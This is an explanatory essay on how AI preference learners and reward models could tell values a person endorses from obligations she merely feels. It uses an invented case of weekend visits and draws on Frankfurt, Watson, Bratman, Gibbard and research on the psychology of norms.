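# Endorsed values and felt obligations in learning human preferences

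## Why a preference learner has to place felt obligations

Preference learning is the part of AI research that tries to infer what people want from their choices, ratings or statements, so that a system can act on it. People often do things because they feel they must, and they do not always agree with the feeling. A system that learns from their behaviour has to treat such a felt obligation as part of what the person values, a pressure on the person, or a claim that other people have on them. In an invented example, Leila has an AI assistant that plans her weekends.

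Leila drives two hours to see her parents every Sunday and feels guilty when she misses a visit. In version A of this case, she is glad to be a daughter who visits and thinks the guilt is about right. In version B, she thinks her family drilled the rule into her, and she wishes she didn't feel bound by it. In version C, she has never asked herself how she feels about it. Her calendar is the same in all three. Now a friend proposes a walk next Sunday, and the assistant must either keep the day free for the visit or offer it to the friend. Leaving the day blank is also a choice, because other plans tend to fill blank days.

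Assistants with roughly this job already exist. Pal (2026) reported in *Personal Intelligence in Search now connects to Google Calendar* that Google has connected the AI mode of its search engine to users' calendars, where it can create events and fit its answers to their schedules. OpenAI offers personal agents called dots, which can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In December 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertised that dots "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the user asks. What matters to Leila differs between the three versions.

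### From choices to scores

A learner can watch what Leila does (economists call the result a revealed preference) or ask her what she wants (a stated preference). *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that recommender systems mostly model users from past behaviour, and that the industry has largely given up on users' own ratings because they predict behaviour less well. Relying on behaviour makes sense if the aim is to predict Leila's next Sunday, but behaviour is the one record that is the same for all three Leilas.

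Chatbot developers rely on comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. In one pair from a public dataset called PRISM, the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the second answer won. Picking the better answer is much easier than writing an ideal one, so developers can collect many of these judgments. They then fit a reward model to the judgments. This is often a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. Finally, they train the chatbot to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behavior.

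The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(a) and r(b) for the scores of two options. The probability that a person picks a over b is then

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further a pulls ahead, the closer the probability comes to one.

Suppose that for ten weeks the assistant shows Leila two drafts of her Sunday, one with the visit (a) and one at home (b), and she picks the visit eight times. The best-fitting scores make the probability of picking the visit 0.8, which requires a gap of about 1.39 between them. If the day at home scores 0 and the visit scores 1.39, exp(0 − 1.39) is about 0.25, and 1 divided by 1.25 is 0.8. Scores of 100 and 101.39 would fit just as well, because only the gap enters the formula. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can therefore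 reveal only differences between scores. A real reward model fits many thousands of pairs in the same way, with the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

### A score without a reason

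All three Leilas picked the visit eight times out of ten, so all three get a gap of 1.39. For the Leila who is glad to visit, the number stands for affection and a view about what daughters owe. For the Leila who resents the rule, it may stand mostly for the wish to avoid a wretched Sunday evening. For the Leila who has never asked herself, nobody, including her, knows what it stands for. The score r does not record these differences. Watching more Sundays would give a more precise estimate of the gap but would not reveal the reason for it, since different motives can produce the same choices.

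Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preference data mix people's values with social pressure, addiction, impulse purchases and passing fads. Their example is someone who puts career before relationships, which "looks identical" in the data whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. The word "preference" is part of the problem. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call it a thin concept: it ranks one option above another, and the ranking can mean that a person is disposed to choose the option, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered. In version B, Leila is disposed to choose the visit, but she may not enjoy it, and she may well think a Sunday at home would be better.

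A chatbot's reward model reads text, though, so its input can include Leila's reason for visiting if she has told her assistant that she only goes because she would feel awful otherwise. But the formula does not settle whether a visit made from guilt should count for less, because guilt is unpleasant, or for more, because guilt shows how seriously she takes it. The answer has to come from the people who supplied the comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that their labels are judgments made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and so are not ground truth in the way that answers to maths problems are. An annotator who grew up with the same rule as Leila might mark the plan with the visit as better out of the same sense of duty that is in question.

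A single score can still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how they want to trade time against comfort or quality against cost. An assistant could help Leila by learning her favourite route to her parents' house this way. Whether she should make the trip at all is a different sort of question, but the assistant would use the same calendar entries for both.

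### Feeling a duty and standing behind it

A felt obligation is a sense that one must do something, whether or not one agrees with it, usually backed by guilt or shame at not doing it. To endorse a desire, norm or value is to stand behind it on reflection, though philosophers disagree about what that consists in. An endorsed value is something a person cares about and endorses, and it may be a duty. A person can feel a duty without endorsing it, endorse it without feeling it, do both, or do neither.

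| | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt** | A nurse would feel terrible about leaving before the handover, and thinks she would be right to. | A man feels guilty when he leaves food on his plate, as his grandmother taught him to, and thinks the rule is silly. |
| **Not felt** | A woman believes she ought to give blood, and feels no pang when another year goes by without it. | A man sends no Christmas cards, does not feel bad about it and sees no reason why he should. |

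Leila belongs with the nurse in version A and with the man and his plate in version B. In version C she has the feeling but hasn't decided whether she agrees with it, so we know her row but not yet her column. Real people will often fall near a border, because guilt and agreement both come in degrees.

People endorse many of the duties they feel, so the table should not be read as a contest between duty and what people really want. The nurse's guilt is what we would expect from someone who cares about her patients, and Leila feels guilty about a missed Sunday in both version A and version B. An assistant that treated guilt as a sign of an unwanted rule would reject promises, parental duties and professional standards along with the clean-plate rule.

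Asking whether a duty came from other people doesn't help much either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish following a social norm merely because it is convenient from caring about other people's interests or the norm itself, as when a parent cares about a child or a feminist wants to uphold a norm of equality. They also hold that many social norms are oppressive and shape people's preferences against their own interests. Families and societies therefore supply both duties that people care about and duties that work against them. In every version of her case, Leila presumably learned nearly all of her beliefs about being a daughter at home.

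But people commonly disown some of what moves them. Franklin and colleagues mention people who harbour sexist or racist instincts that they want not to have. The opposite case is the woman who thinks she ought to give blood but doesn't, and doesn't feel guilty about it. An assistant would not learn of this duty from her choices or moods, though she might be grateful for a reminder.

### Two ways to get Leila wrong

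The assistant can serve a pressure as if it were a value. In version B, Leila wanted the rule to lose its hold, but the assistant enforces it by blocking out every Sunday, turning down the walk on her behalf and reminding her on Friday to fill the tank. The drive takes four hours a week, or about two hundred a year. She also loses whatever else she might have built in that time, including friendships with people who stop proposing walks, and any chance to find out what a Sunday without the visit is like. The mistake can also reinforce itself. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour and preferences shape each other, and that a recommender system can set off a runaway loop between them. Blocking out Sunday makes a visit more likely, the assistant records the visit as another choice in favour of visiting, and the gap between the scores widens.

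The assistant can also mistake a real commitment for pressure and discard it. In version A, it registers the long drive and the guilty messages after a missed week, infers that Leila would be happier without the obligation, and accepts the walk. If this continues, Leila will visit her parents less often. She will lose time with them that she cannot put off indefinitely, because they are getting older, and she will come to see herself as a less dependable daughter. It is also somewhat insulting to treat her devotion as a symptom. *Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 paper on how preferences shift while people use AI systems, notes that a person may later regret what satisfied an immediate preference, while "actions that feel costly in the moment may ultimately be affirmed", so a tiring drive is weak evidence that Leila would rather not have made it.

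In version C the assistant cannot yet make either error in quite this form, because Leila has no settled view for it to get wrong, but it can still do harm. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on older psychological work to argue that preferences rarely exist fully formed, ready to be extracted, and that in new situations people form them by reflecting. If so, an assistant that guards Leila's Sundays for years, or quietly gives them away, may settle the matter before she has thought about it and deprive her of the chance to make up her own mind.

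Even if the assistant knew which version was true, it would not know everything it needed to. In version B, Leila might want only weakly to be rid of the rule but strongly want to see her parents. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak preference about one's own preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, so cancelling every visit could be a mistake even though she rejects the rule behind them. Her parents also have an interest in whether she visits, and perhaps a claim on her that does not depend on her agreement.

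AI companies now ask their models to weigh considerations of this kind. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, states that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as the specific instructions they receive. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing, and to give weight to the interests of third parties. These considerations mostly favour the same plan for the Leila who is glad to visit, but they may conflict for the Leila who resents the rule. She asks for a plan that includes the visit and has every right to run her own weekends, but she might flourish with fewer Sundays on the motorway.

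The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. If the assistant gives away a Sunday Leila treasures, she will probably complain that week, and it can learn from the complaint. If it protects a Sunday she would love to have back, she drives to her parents' house as she would have anyway and has nothing in particular to report. A developer who relied on complaints to find mistakes would therefore tend to fix the discarded commitments and leave the pressures in place.

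## What it is to endorse a desire

In version B, Leila visits her parents because she would feel guilty if she didn't, and she wishes the rule influenced her less. The guilt is hers, yet she regards it as something that happens to her. She lacks what philosophers call identification, in which a desire is a person's own in a fuller sense than simply occurring in her mind. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what that fuller sense is, and each answer gives Leila's assistant something different to look for.

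### Wanting to want

The best-known answer comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Gary Watson's anthology *Free Will*, 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as drive to one's parents or stay at home. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. A person's will, in Frankfurt's terms, is the desire that actually moves her to act. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition. By forming it, she identifies with that desire and withdraws from competing ones.

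A second-order desire is easy to confuse with a second-order volition. Frankfurt's example of someone with only the desire is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and may even arrange things so that taking it is impossible. Leila's complaint, "I wish I didn't feel I had to go", could mean two things. She may want the guilt to stop determining what she does on Sundays, which is a second-order volition against it. Or she may only find the guilt unpleasant, as a strict conscience often is, and still want it to determine what she does for as long as she feels it.

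Frankfurt's 1971 essay also compares three people who depend on the same drug and always end up taking it. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it. He wants his desire to abstain to be his will, so when he gives in to the craving he can fairly describe it as a force other than his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade he would try to restore it. Frankfurt calls the third addict a wanton because he has no view about his desires. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, and he may also want to abstain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

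In version B, Leila is in the position of the unwilling addict, provided she wants a motive other than guilt to decide what she does. That motive could be a wish to stay at home, but it could also be affection for her parents. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, describes a person who would like to act from warm and generous feelings but acts from envy instead. Leila might likewise want to visit her parents out of affection but find that she goes out of guilt. She would then want the visits but reject the motive, and an assistant that cancelled the visits would have misunderstood her complaint.

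In version A, Leila might be sorry if her guilt faded, just as the willing addict would be sorry to lose his craving. In version C, she is a wanton on this one subject. The term is less harsh than it sounds, because Frankfurt accepts that adults sometimes act wantonly.

### Why should the higher desire win?

A second-order volition is only a preference, and Frankfurt allows that a person may form one without seriously considering what is at stake. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why such a preference should have any special authority. Suppose Leila wants to visit, wants to stay at home, and wants her desire to stay at home to be the one she acts on. She now has three desires instead of two, and it isn't obvious why the second-order one should determine which of the others is really hers. She might not even care whether it prevails, in which case she is a wanton about her second-order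 desires. We could add a third-order desire that backs the second-order one, but the same question would arise about that desire, and so on without end.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971, arguing that a person can end it by identifying "decisively" with a first-order desire, because this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson objected that if being decisive just means refusing to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. If it means more than that, he argued, then the commitment explains endorsement, rather than the orders of desire. And a person can commit herself directly to a course of action, without any desire about her desires.

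Watson also thought that Frankfurt had the usual order backwards. People deciding what to do generally start by asking what would be best, rather than by choosing among their desires. Leila, for example, asks what would be best to do on Sunday. If she concludes that she should see her friend, she will also want to act on her desire to do so, but only because she has already judged that plan to be better.

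Watson instead distinguishes valuing something from wanting it, a distinction he traces to Plato. To value something is to think it good or worthwhile. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, are part of a good, fulfilling and defensible life. She can want something without valuing it at all. Watson's example is a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees no merit in doing it, not even a little that other considerations outweigh.

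This theory's answer to the regress is that nobody can step back from all her values at once. Leila can reject one of her values only by relying on others, and if she tried to reject them all, she would have no point of view from which to do it.

Watson then turns to attitudes left over from upbringing, and one of his examples is close to Leila's. A person may be reluctant to move away from her family, and feel guilty at the thought, solely because of how she was raised and not because of any present judgement about her duties or interests. Someone else may have learned to avoid divorce in all cases and still recoil from it after they no longer see any justification for staying married. Watson groups these attitudes with hunger and anger because they too persist whatever the person judges. In Freud's terms, he says, a person can be as dissociated from the super-ego (roughly, internalized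 parental rules) as from the id (the source of raw appetite).

Watson's account depends on whether Leila now thinks the weekly visits are worth making, and Version B does not include quite enough information to tell. Her belief that her family drilled the rule into her is only about where the rule came from.

One way to find out would be to ask what Leila would lose if she skipped a visit and felt no guilt. Watson contrasts a celibate who sees something good in sex but more in abstinence with a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work. The celibate gives something up by abstaining, while the other man, in his own view, loses nothing. If Leila would still lose an afternoon she cares about by staying home, she values the visit to some degree; otherwise, the visit was only a way to stop the guilt. Watson agrees that any desire that causes suffering gives a person a reason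 to deal with it, but this is a reason to get rid of the desire, which a person can do by satisfying it or, he mentions, by using tranquillisers or cold showers.

A learner that has only Leila's calendar can't apply this test. Watson expected valuing something to be hard to distinguish from merely wanting it by behaviour, because valuing something partly involves wanting it, and people try to get what they want whether or not they value it. Behaviour can sometimes be evidence against a value, since a person who is never inclined to act on it probably doesn't hold it. But Leila drives to her parents nearly every week, so her behaviour provides no such evidence.

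### Acceptance in place of approval

In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters lists decisive commitment, identification, wholeheartedness and satisfaction among the ideas Frankfurt introduced as he revised his account to stop the regress, and questions how far they succeed. A person is wholehearted about a desire when she has no reservations or conflict about it, and satisfied when she has no interest in changing her condition. These two ideas are the more promising because each describes an absence, which doesn't need a further desire to approve of it.

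In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, his 2004 Stanford lectures, Frankfurt describes identification as largely the default. People accept most of what they find in their minds so easily that they don't notice doing it. They may accept it enthusiastically or "in weary resignation". Frankfurt takes from Spinoza the idea that the highest good one can hope for is acquiescence to oneself, or willing acceptance of one's motives.

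The opposite of accepting a desire is what Frankfurt calls externalizing it. A person who externalizes a desire gives it no place in her order of priorities, not even a low one. It may still overpower her, but it has no legitimate authority over her. In version B, Leila's wish to be free of the rule shows that she isn't satisfied, but not that she has externalized the guilt. If she still counts the prospect of a miserable Sunday evening as a point against the walk, even a minor one, she has given it a place in her deliberation and is better described as ambivalent.

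This account seems to count giving up as a form of endorsement. Suppose that after ten years Leila stops wishing things were different. The rule and the guilt have not changed, and she has merely grown tired of minding. Frankfurt's words about weary resignation suggest that the motive is now her own. If so, her family can turn a pressure into an endorsed value by keeping it up until she stops minding. The account also seems to imply that Leila in version C has accepted the guilt by default, because she has never objected to it, although endorsement in the ordinary sense requires some reflection and she has done none.

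It is also doubtful that we should aim for inner harmony. Feldman and Hazlett argue in *In Defense of Ambivalence* that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. Leila might be an example. While she is torn, she keeps seeing both her parents and her friends and thinking about what she owes to each. An assistant that tried to resolve her ambivalence could push her into dropping her parents or her friends.

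### Policies about what counts

The philosopher Michael Bratman looks for a person's standpoint in her plans. Someone who has adopted a plan normally carries it out unless she finds a special reason to reconsider. A policy is an open-ended plan for situations of a certain type, and the important policies set how much weight each of a person's own motives should get when she deliberates. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, explains this theory in detail before attacking the picture of unified agents behind it. Millgram compares these policies to the decisions of a recruitment committee, which might agree to give an applicant's field a great deal of weight, use affirmative action as a tie-breaker and ignore rank.

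In this theory, a person identifies with a desire if she has a policy of treating it as a reason. The policy must actually guide her and must not conflict with her other policies of the same kind. She must also have a better reason for holding it than convenience. She need not believe that the desire gave her a reason before she adopted the policy.

Bratman answers Watson's question about authority by drawing on the idea, which goes back to John Locke, that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. A policy about what to count as a reason shapes and connects a person's decisions over years, so it has a better claim to represent that person than a passing desire does.

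Policies can also settle questions that judgement leaves open. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. He can't rank loyalty to one above loyalty to the other, so whichever he chooses, he acts on something he values. But if he decides to stay and then changes his mind, Bratman thinks the young man governs his life over time less fully than if he had kept to his decision. His commitment to staying gives his duty to his mother a standing in his life that his judgement alone did not.

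For Leila, a policy might run like this: when I plan a weekend, my parents' company and their need for help count, and the prospect of feeling awful on Sunday night does not. That would disown the guilt without ruling out the visits. The numbers from her ten recorded Sundays can illustrate the effect. Her choices gave the visit a lead of 1.39 over a day at home, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8. Suppose that 0.5 of the lead came from affection and 0.89 from guilt, and that the two simply add up. If guilt gets no weight, the lead falls to 0.5 and the probability of a visit becomes

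1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62

She would go about six Sundays in ten. The split is made up, and no one could infer the real one from her choices alone. But if the assistant ever learned the real split, it could use a policy to decide what to do with it, which it could not do with only a wish to feel less guilty.

In version B, Leila has only a bare wish. She has not decided how her guilt should count, so on Bratman's theory she has neither endorsed nor disowned it. A policy would not always settle the matter either. Millgram worries that a person can follow a policy that isn't really her own. He mentions universities whose honour codes require staff to pretend that students never cheat. A professor can keep up the pretence in everything she says and does about a suspicious essay while remaining certain that the student cheated. Leila could likewise plan every weekend by "family comes first"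 while privately thinking it nonsense.

### Why guilt is harder than addiction

Philosophers often use addiction as their example, which makes identification look easier to detect than it is. A craving for heroin doesn't come with the thought that taking heroin is the right thing to do. Guilt does come with such a thought, such as "I ought to go, and I would be a bad daughter if I didn't." Watson noticed that attitudes acquired in childhood also seem more like evaluations than appetites, because people express them in evaluative language ("divorce is wicked") and feel guilty when they act against them. He still denies that they are values, since a person can have the attitude and judge the opposite. But someone who asks Leila whether she thinks she should visit may mistake the guilt in her answer for her considered view.

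The same confusion can affect every test described so far. Parents who teach a child to visit often also teach her that a good daughter is glad to. Leila may then feel guilty about her reluctance as well as the missed Sundays, and wish she wanted to go. That wish is a second-order desire in favour of visiting. If she also wants the desire to visit to prevail, Frankfurt's 1971 account would count this as endorsement, even though it comes from the rule she complains about. She could adopt a policy of putting family first for the same reason, and she might not resist at all because resisting would feel like a further offence.

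Watson's appeal to what a person thinks in a cool moment offers some protection against mistaking a passing desire for an endorsed one. He describes desires that make a person think their object worth pursuing only while she feels them. If Leila says on Friday that of course she must go, and on Tuesday that the weekly visits are pointless, Tuesday's answer probably deserves more trust. Hunger and anger pass, and people can then think again. But guilt about her parents may still be there on Tuesday, in which case Leila never gets to consider the question without it.

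In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson raises a more general version of the problem. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* describes a society that conditions its citizens to like their place in it. Those citizens might well have second-order volitions that work perfectly. Watson admits that his own theory has the same difficulty. Some philosophers therefore add conditions on how a desire came about.

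Leila's guilt may still be evidence of her values. Frankfurt treats guilt as anger directed at oneself, and thinks moral anger makes sense when someone has deliberately injured an ideal that we love. On this view, Leila's guilt might be a sign that she cares about being a good daughter more than she likes to admit. Frankfurt also stresses that people are often wrong about what they love, so she could be mistaken when she says her family drilled the rule into her. But guilt isn't proof of love, as the example of the man who can't leave food on his plate shows.

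### "I can do no other"

If Leila says that she simply has to go, this too could mean more than one thing. Martin Luther supposedly said, "Here I stand. I can do no other." *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* observes that people who quote the line are thinking of his composure and don't see his inability to act otherwise as a deficit. Few people would attribute composure to an addict, who may also be unable to act otherwise.

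Frankfurt uses the term "volitional necessity" for the kind of "must" that belongs to the person. Someone subject to it has the power and skill to do something but cannot bring herself to do it. She may even believe she ought to, as Huckleberry Finn does when he can't bring himself to turn in a runaway slave. Volitional necessity usually comes from love, by which Frankfurt means an involuntary concern for someone or something for its own sake. Love in this sense needn't involve any particular feeling. A lover can't help counting the good of the beloved as a reason to act, and often as a decisive one.

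Compulsions and addictions can be as strong and lasting as love. For Frankfurt, the difference is that people submit to a compulsion unwillingly, because it forces them, whereas a wholehearted lover endorses the constraint that love places on her. Her love may be irresistible, but its power over her is her own. She could perhaps take steps to make her love fade, but she can't bring herself to take them.

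One test is whether Leila would take a pill that removed her guilt about missed Sundays and changed nothing else. In version A she would probably refuse it, as many parents would refuse a drug that stopped them worrying about their children. In version B she might be eager to take it. The test isn't perfect, because she might refuse the pill only out of guilt at the thought of taking it. A somewhat better test is whether she would be relieved to wake up and find the guilt gone, since then she would not have had to do anything disloyal.

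In version B, Leila may well be under both kinds of must. She can't help caring about her parents, and if her father fell ill she would drive to him within the hour. She also feels that she has to visit every Sunday, whether or not anyone needs her. Both lead her to visit, but her concern for her father expresses who she is, while the weekly rule oppresses her. An assistant could help with the rule, for instance by suggesting a fortnightly visit, without treating the concern as a problem.

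Frankfurt acknowledges that his contrast is clearest for people who are of one mind. For simplicity, he assumes that lovers never waver, but he concedes that often the most one can say is that part of a person loves something and part of her does not. Leila is probably divided in this way. The contrast still helps, because it directs attention to whether she would keep her felt obligation if she could lose it, rather than to how strongly she feels it.

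### What a learner would look for

Leila's case lacks the detail needed to apply several of these accounts, so another invented case shows better where they differ. Every New Year, Erik writes letters by hand to eleven relatives, and he feels guilty if one is late. He would rather not be moved by the urge to write them. If asked in a calm moment, he would say that the letters no longer do anyone any good, since the family now keeps in touch by phone. But years ago, when his grandmother was alive and loved getting hers, he made it a policy that the letters come before anything else in the first week of January. He has never reconsidered the policy, still plans by it, and has long since stopped fighting the urge.

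| Account | What to look for | Leila, version B | Erik |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frankfurt in 1971** | Wishes about which desires should move one to act | Not endorsed, if she wants the guilt to stop deciding | Not endorsed |
| **Watson** | Calm judgements about what is worth doing | Undecided until she judges the visits themselves | Not endorsed |
| **Bratman** | Standing policies about what counts as a reason | Undecided, since she has no policy | Endorsed |
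| **Frankfurt in 2004** | Absence of inner resistance | Not endorsed while she resists | Endorsed, in weary resignation |

An assistant that followed Bratman would clear Erik's first week of January, and one that followed Watson might ask him whether he still wants to write the letters. Asking seems better here, because the reason for his policy no longer holds. For Sartre's young man, however, Watson's test would leave an assistant with two values and no way to choose between them, whereas the young man's decision to stay would give it a basis for acting.

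Absence of resistance is the riskiest test of endorsement for a machine to use. An assistant can observe that Leila hasn't complained about her guilt, but not whether she is at peace with it, and people have many reasons for not complaining to an assistant. If the assistant took her silence as acceptance, it would treat the guilt as her own in version C, and also in version B unless she happened to mention that she minds.

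## How a norm can be felt without being endorsed

Guilt can keep Leila driving to see her parents long after she has concluded that the rule behind her guilt is bad. Theories of endorsement describe what she lacks, but they don't explain why she still goes. Many philosophers and psychologists who study norms (the mostly unwritten rules about what people must, may and must not do) think that a rule can motivate a person without involving her judgement at all.

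### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

In his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from being in its grip. Roughly, a person accepts a norm if she is disposed to let it guide her and to speak up for it when people freely discuss how to act and feel. A norm can also have her in its grip, moving her even though she would not speak up for it. Birch's *In the Grip of a Norm* notes that Gibbard thought acceptance required language and was unique to humans, whereas a norm can grip a dog.

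People accept norms for feelings as well as for actions. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard explains his view that to call an action admirable is to say that admiring it is warranted. In version A, Leila accepts norms that warrant her guilt, and in version B she does not.

Gibbard illustrated the distinction with the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. *Obedience to Authority* (Milgram, 1974) describes the basic design, in which a participant receives instructions that conflict more and more with conscience and either complies or refuses. In the usual version, the participant presses switches that supposedly give a man in the next room electric shocks, from 15 to 450 volts, whenever he makes a mistake in a memory test. The man is an actor and receives no shocks. If the participant hesitates, the experimenter replies that the experiment requires them to continue.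 In the first version Milgram published, 26 of 40 participants went to 450 volts, many of them sweating, trembling and protesting.

Most of these people would have agreed beforehand that nobody should torture a stranger for a memory study, so they accepted a norm that required them to stop. But they had also learned all their lives to be polite, do their part and follow instructions from whoever is in charge. In Gibbard's reading, they were in the grip of these norms. They probably also accepted them for ordinary purposes, but not as a reason to ignore a man's screams. Similarly, Leila may agree that daughters owe their parents some visits but reject the weight that the rule has on a particular Sunday.

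A norm can have this effect even when nobody is giving orders. *Obedience without orders* discusses a participant who completed one version of Milgram's experiment without any direct orders, and attributes this to the implicit demands of the situation. Similarly, Leila can feel obliged on Sunday morning without a call from her mother.

Part of Milgram's result has held up well. *Obedience to Authority*, from FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, summarizes a partial replication in which 70% of participants were willing to go past 150 volts, against 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Psychologists disagree more about why people continue. Some argue that Milgram's participants believed in the scientific project and wanted to help it. If so, they accepted the norm they were following, at least in the room, and are poor examples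 of Gibbard's distinction. The participants who trembled and protested are better examples.

Birch argues that being "in the grip" can mean anything from a bare tendency to act in some way to much more sophisticated guidance, all below the level of reflection. Leila might just feel restless if she is at home on a Sunday. Or she might fill the tank on Friday, leave a party early on Saturday and buy her father's favourite bread on the way, without once thinking about the rule. On Birch's view, such careful planning can happen without any reflection, though an assistant could easily mistake it for commitment.

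### The norm system

*A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) sets out an influential model in which two linked mechanisms explain how people pick up norms and act on them. The first detects cues that a rule is in force, infers the rule and passes it to the second. As a girl, Leila might have noticed that her parents drove to her grandmother's house every Sunday and that her mother went quiet when an uncle failed to turn up. The second mechanism stores the rule in a "norm database", detects when it applies, and produces motives to comply and to punish people who don't. As an adult, Leila therefore feels on Sunday morning that she has to go, and if her brother stays at home she is cross with him. She might be cross with him even in version B, where she thinks the rule is a bad one.

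People acquire many of their norms early. Sripada and Stich cite a comparison of children and adults in Hyde Park, Illinois, and Bhubaneswar, India, in which most of the differences in moral norms were present by the age of seven. Adults often teach rules explicitly, through repeated instructions, commands and threats, but children can also acquire a rule before they see anyone punished for breaking it. No one has to teach them to get angry at people who break rules. If Leila learned her rule this way, she had it long before she could have assessed it.

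The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter measured the motive to punish in an experiment that Sripada and Stich describe. In it, 240 people played a game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money and could keep them or invest them in a group project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so everyone got 32 if all invested everything, and 20 if nobody invested. A player who kept everything while the other three invested everything did best, with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44. In one condition, players could then spend 1 unit to take 3 from another player. The groups changed after each of the six rounds and everyone was anonymous, so a player could gain nothing by punishing. Even so, 84.3% punished at least once, and 34.3% did so five times or more.

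These results are good evidence that norms can move people when there is no reward for following or enforcing them. They don't show that norms can move people against their own judgement, because most of the players presumably thought that freeloading was unfair. The model does predict that this can happen, though. Sripada and Stich hold that the acquisition mechanism starts on its own and can't be turned off, although it may gradually shut down after adolescence. Any rule that reaches the database automatically comes with a motive to follow it. Leila can change her mind about the rule without removing it from the database.

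A person can resist the motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the example of a diner who feels the pull of the rule about leaving a 20% tip but stiffs the waiter anyway. Resisting may take effort, though. The philosopher Daniel Kelly argues in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* that internalized norms prompt behaviour directly, without practical reasoning, so a person who wants to break one often has to inhibit the impulse to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2009 study by Thomas Baumgartner and colleagues as a sign that breaking a promise may require self-control, but says the details remain unclear. The study used brain imaging, which provides only indirect evidence of effort.

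In version B, Leila may need self-control to stay at home, though we usually think of self-control as what gets people to do their duty. She spent two of the ten Sundays in her assistant's records at home. In version A, these may have been lapses, when she gave in to tiredness. In version B, they may have been the two times she managed to do what she thought best. A learner that treated her rarer choices as mistakes would be right in version A but wrong in version B.

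### Known, incentivized, internalized, avowed

Kelly classifies norms by how a person holds them rather than by their content, so the same rule can appear in every row of the table.

| How a person holds the rule | Example | Leila's rule, held this way |
|---|---|---|
| **Merely known** | A fan knows the NBA rule book thoroughly but never plays basketball. | She knows that some families expect weekly visits, and it doesn't move her. |
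| **Incentivized** | A driver who loves speed stays under 55 mph to avoid a ticket. | She goes because her mother sulks for days if she doesn't. |
| **Internalized** | A traveller tips at a roadside restaurant she will never see again. | She feels she has to go even if nobody would reproach her. |
| **Avowed** | Someone resolves to write in a journal for 30 minutes every day. | She thinks about it carefully and decides to go every week. |

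The driver in Kelly's example speeds up as soon as the limit rises to 80 mph or she reaches a stretch of road she knows has no police. A similar test for Leila would be to imagine that her parents stopped commenting on the visits she missed but enjoyed her visits as much as ever, with nothing else changed. If she no longer felt she had to go, the rule was only incentivized. If she still felt she had to, she has probably internalized it.

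Guilt complicates this test because it is also a kind of penalty. One definition that Kelly collects describes internalized norms as partly enforced by internal sanctions such as guilt and shame, and another describes acting on the norm as an end in itself. Kelly emphasizes what the definitions share, but they suggest different accounts of Leila. If she follows the rule to avoid guilt, she resembles the speeding driver, except that her penalty is internal. If she follows it as an end in itself, guilt is merely how she feels when she fails. A pill that removed only her guilt would end her sense of obligation in the first case but not in the second. Self-determination theory draws a related distinction between introjected motives, such as avoiding guilt, and identified ones, where a person finds the act worthwhile.

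Kelly suspects that avowed norms rely on quite different psychological mechanisms from internalized ones, a contrast he developed in a 2022 paper, *Two Ways to Adopt a Norm*. If he is right, that would help explain why Leila can decide against a rule and still feel it, and why the woman who thinks she ought to give blood doesn't feel bad when she doesn't. Some philosophers would question the woman's case. Suikkanen's taxonomy in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution* includes a family of views on which judging an act to be right consists partly in being motivated to do it. On those views, if she has no inclination at all to give blood, she doesn't really judge that she should.

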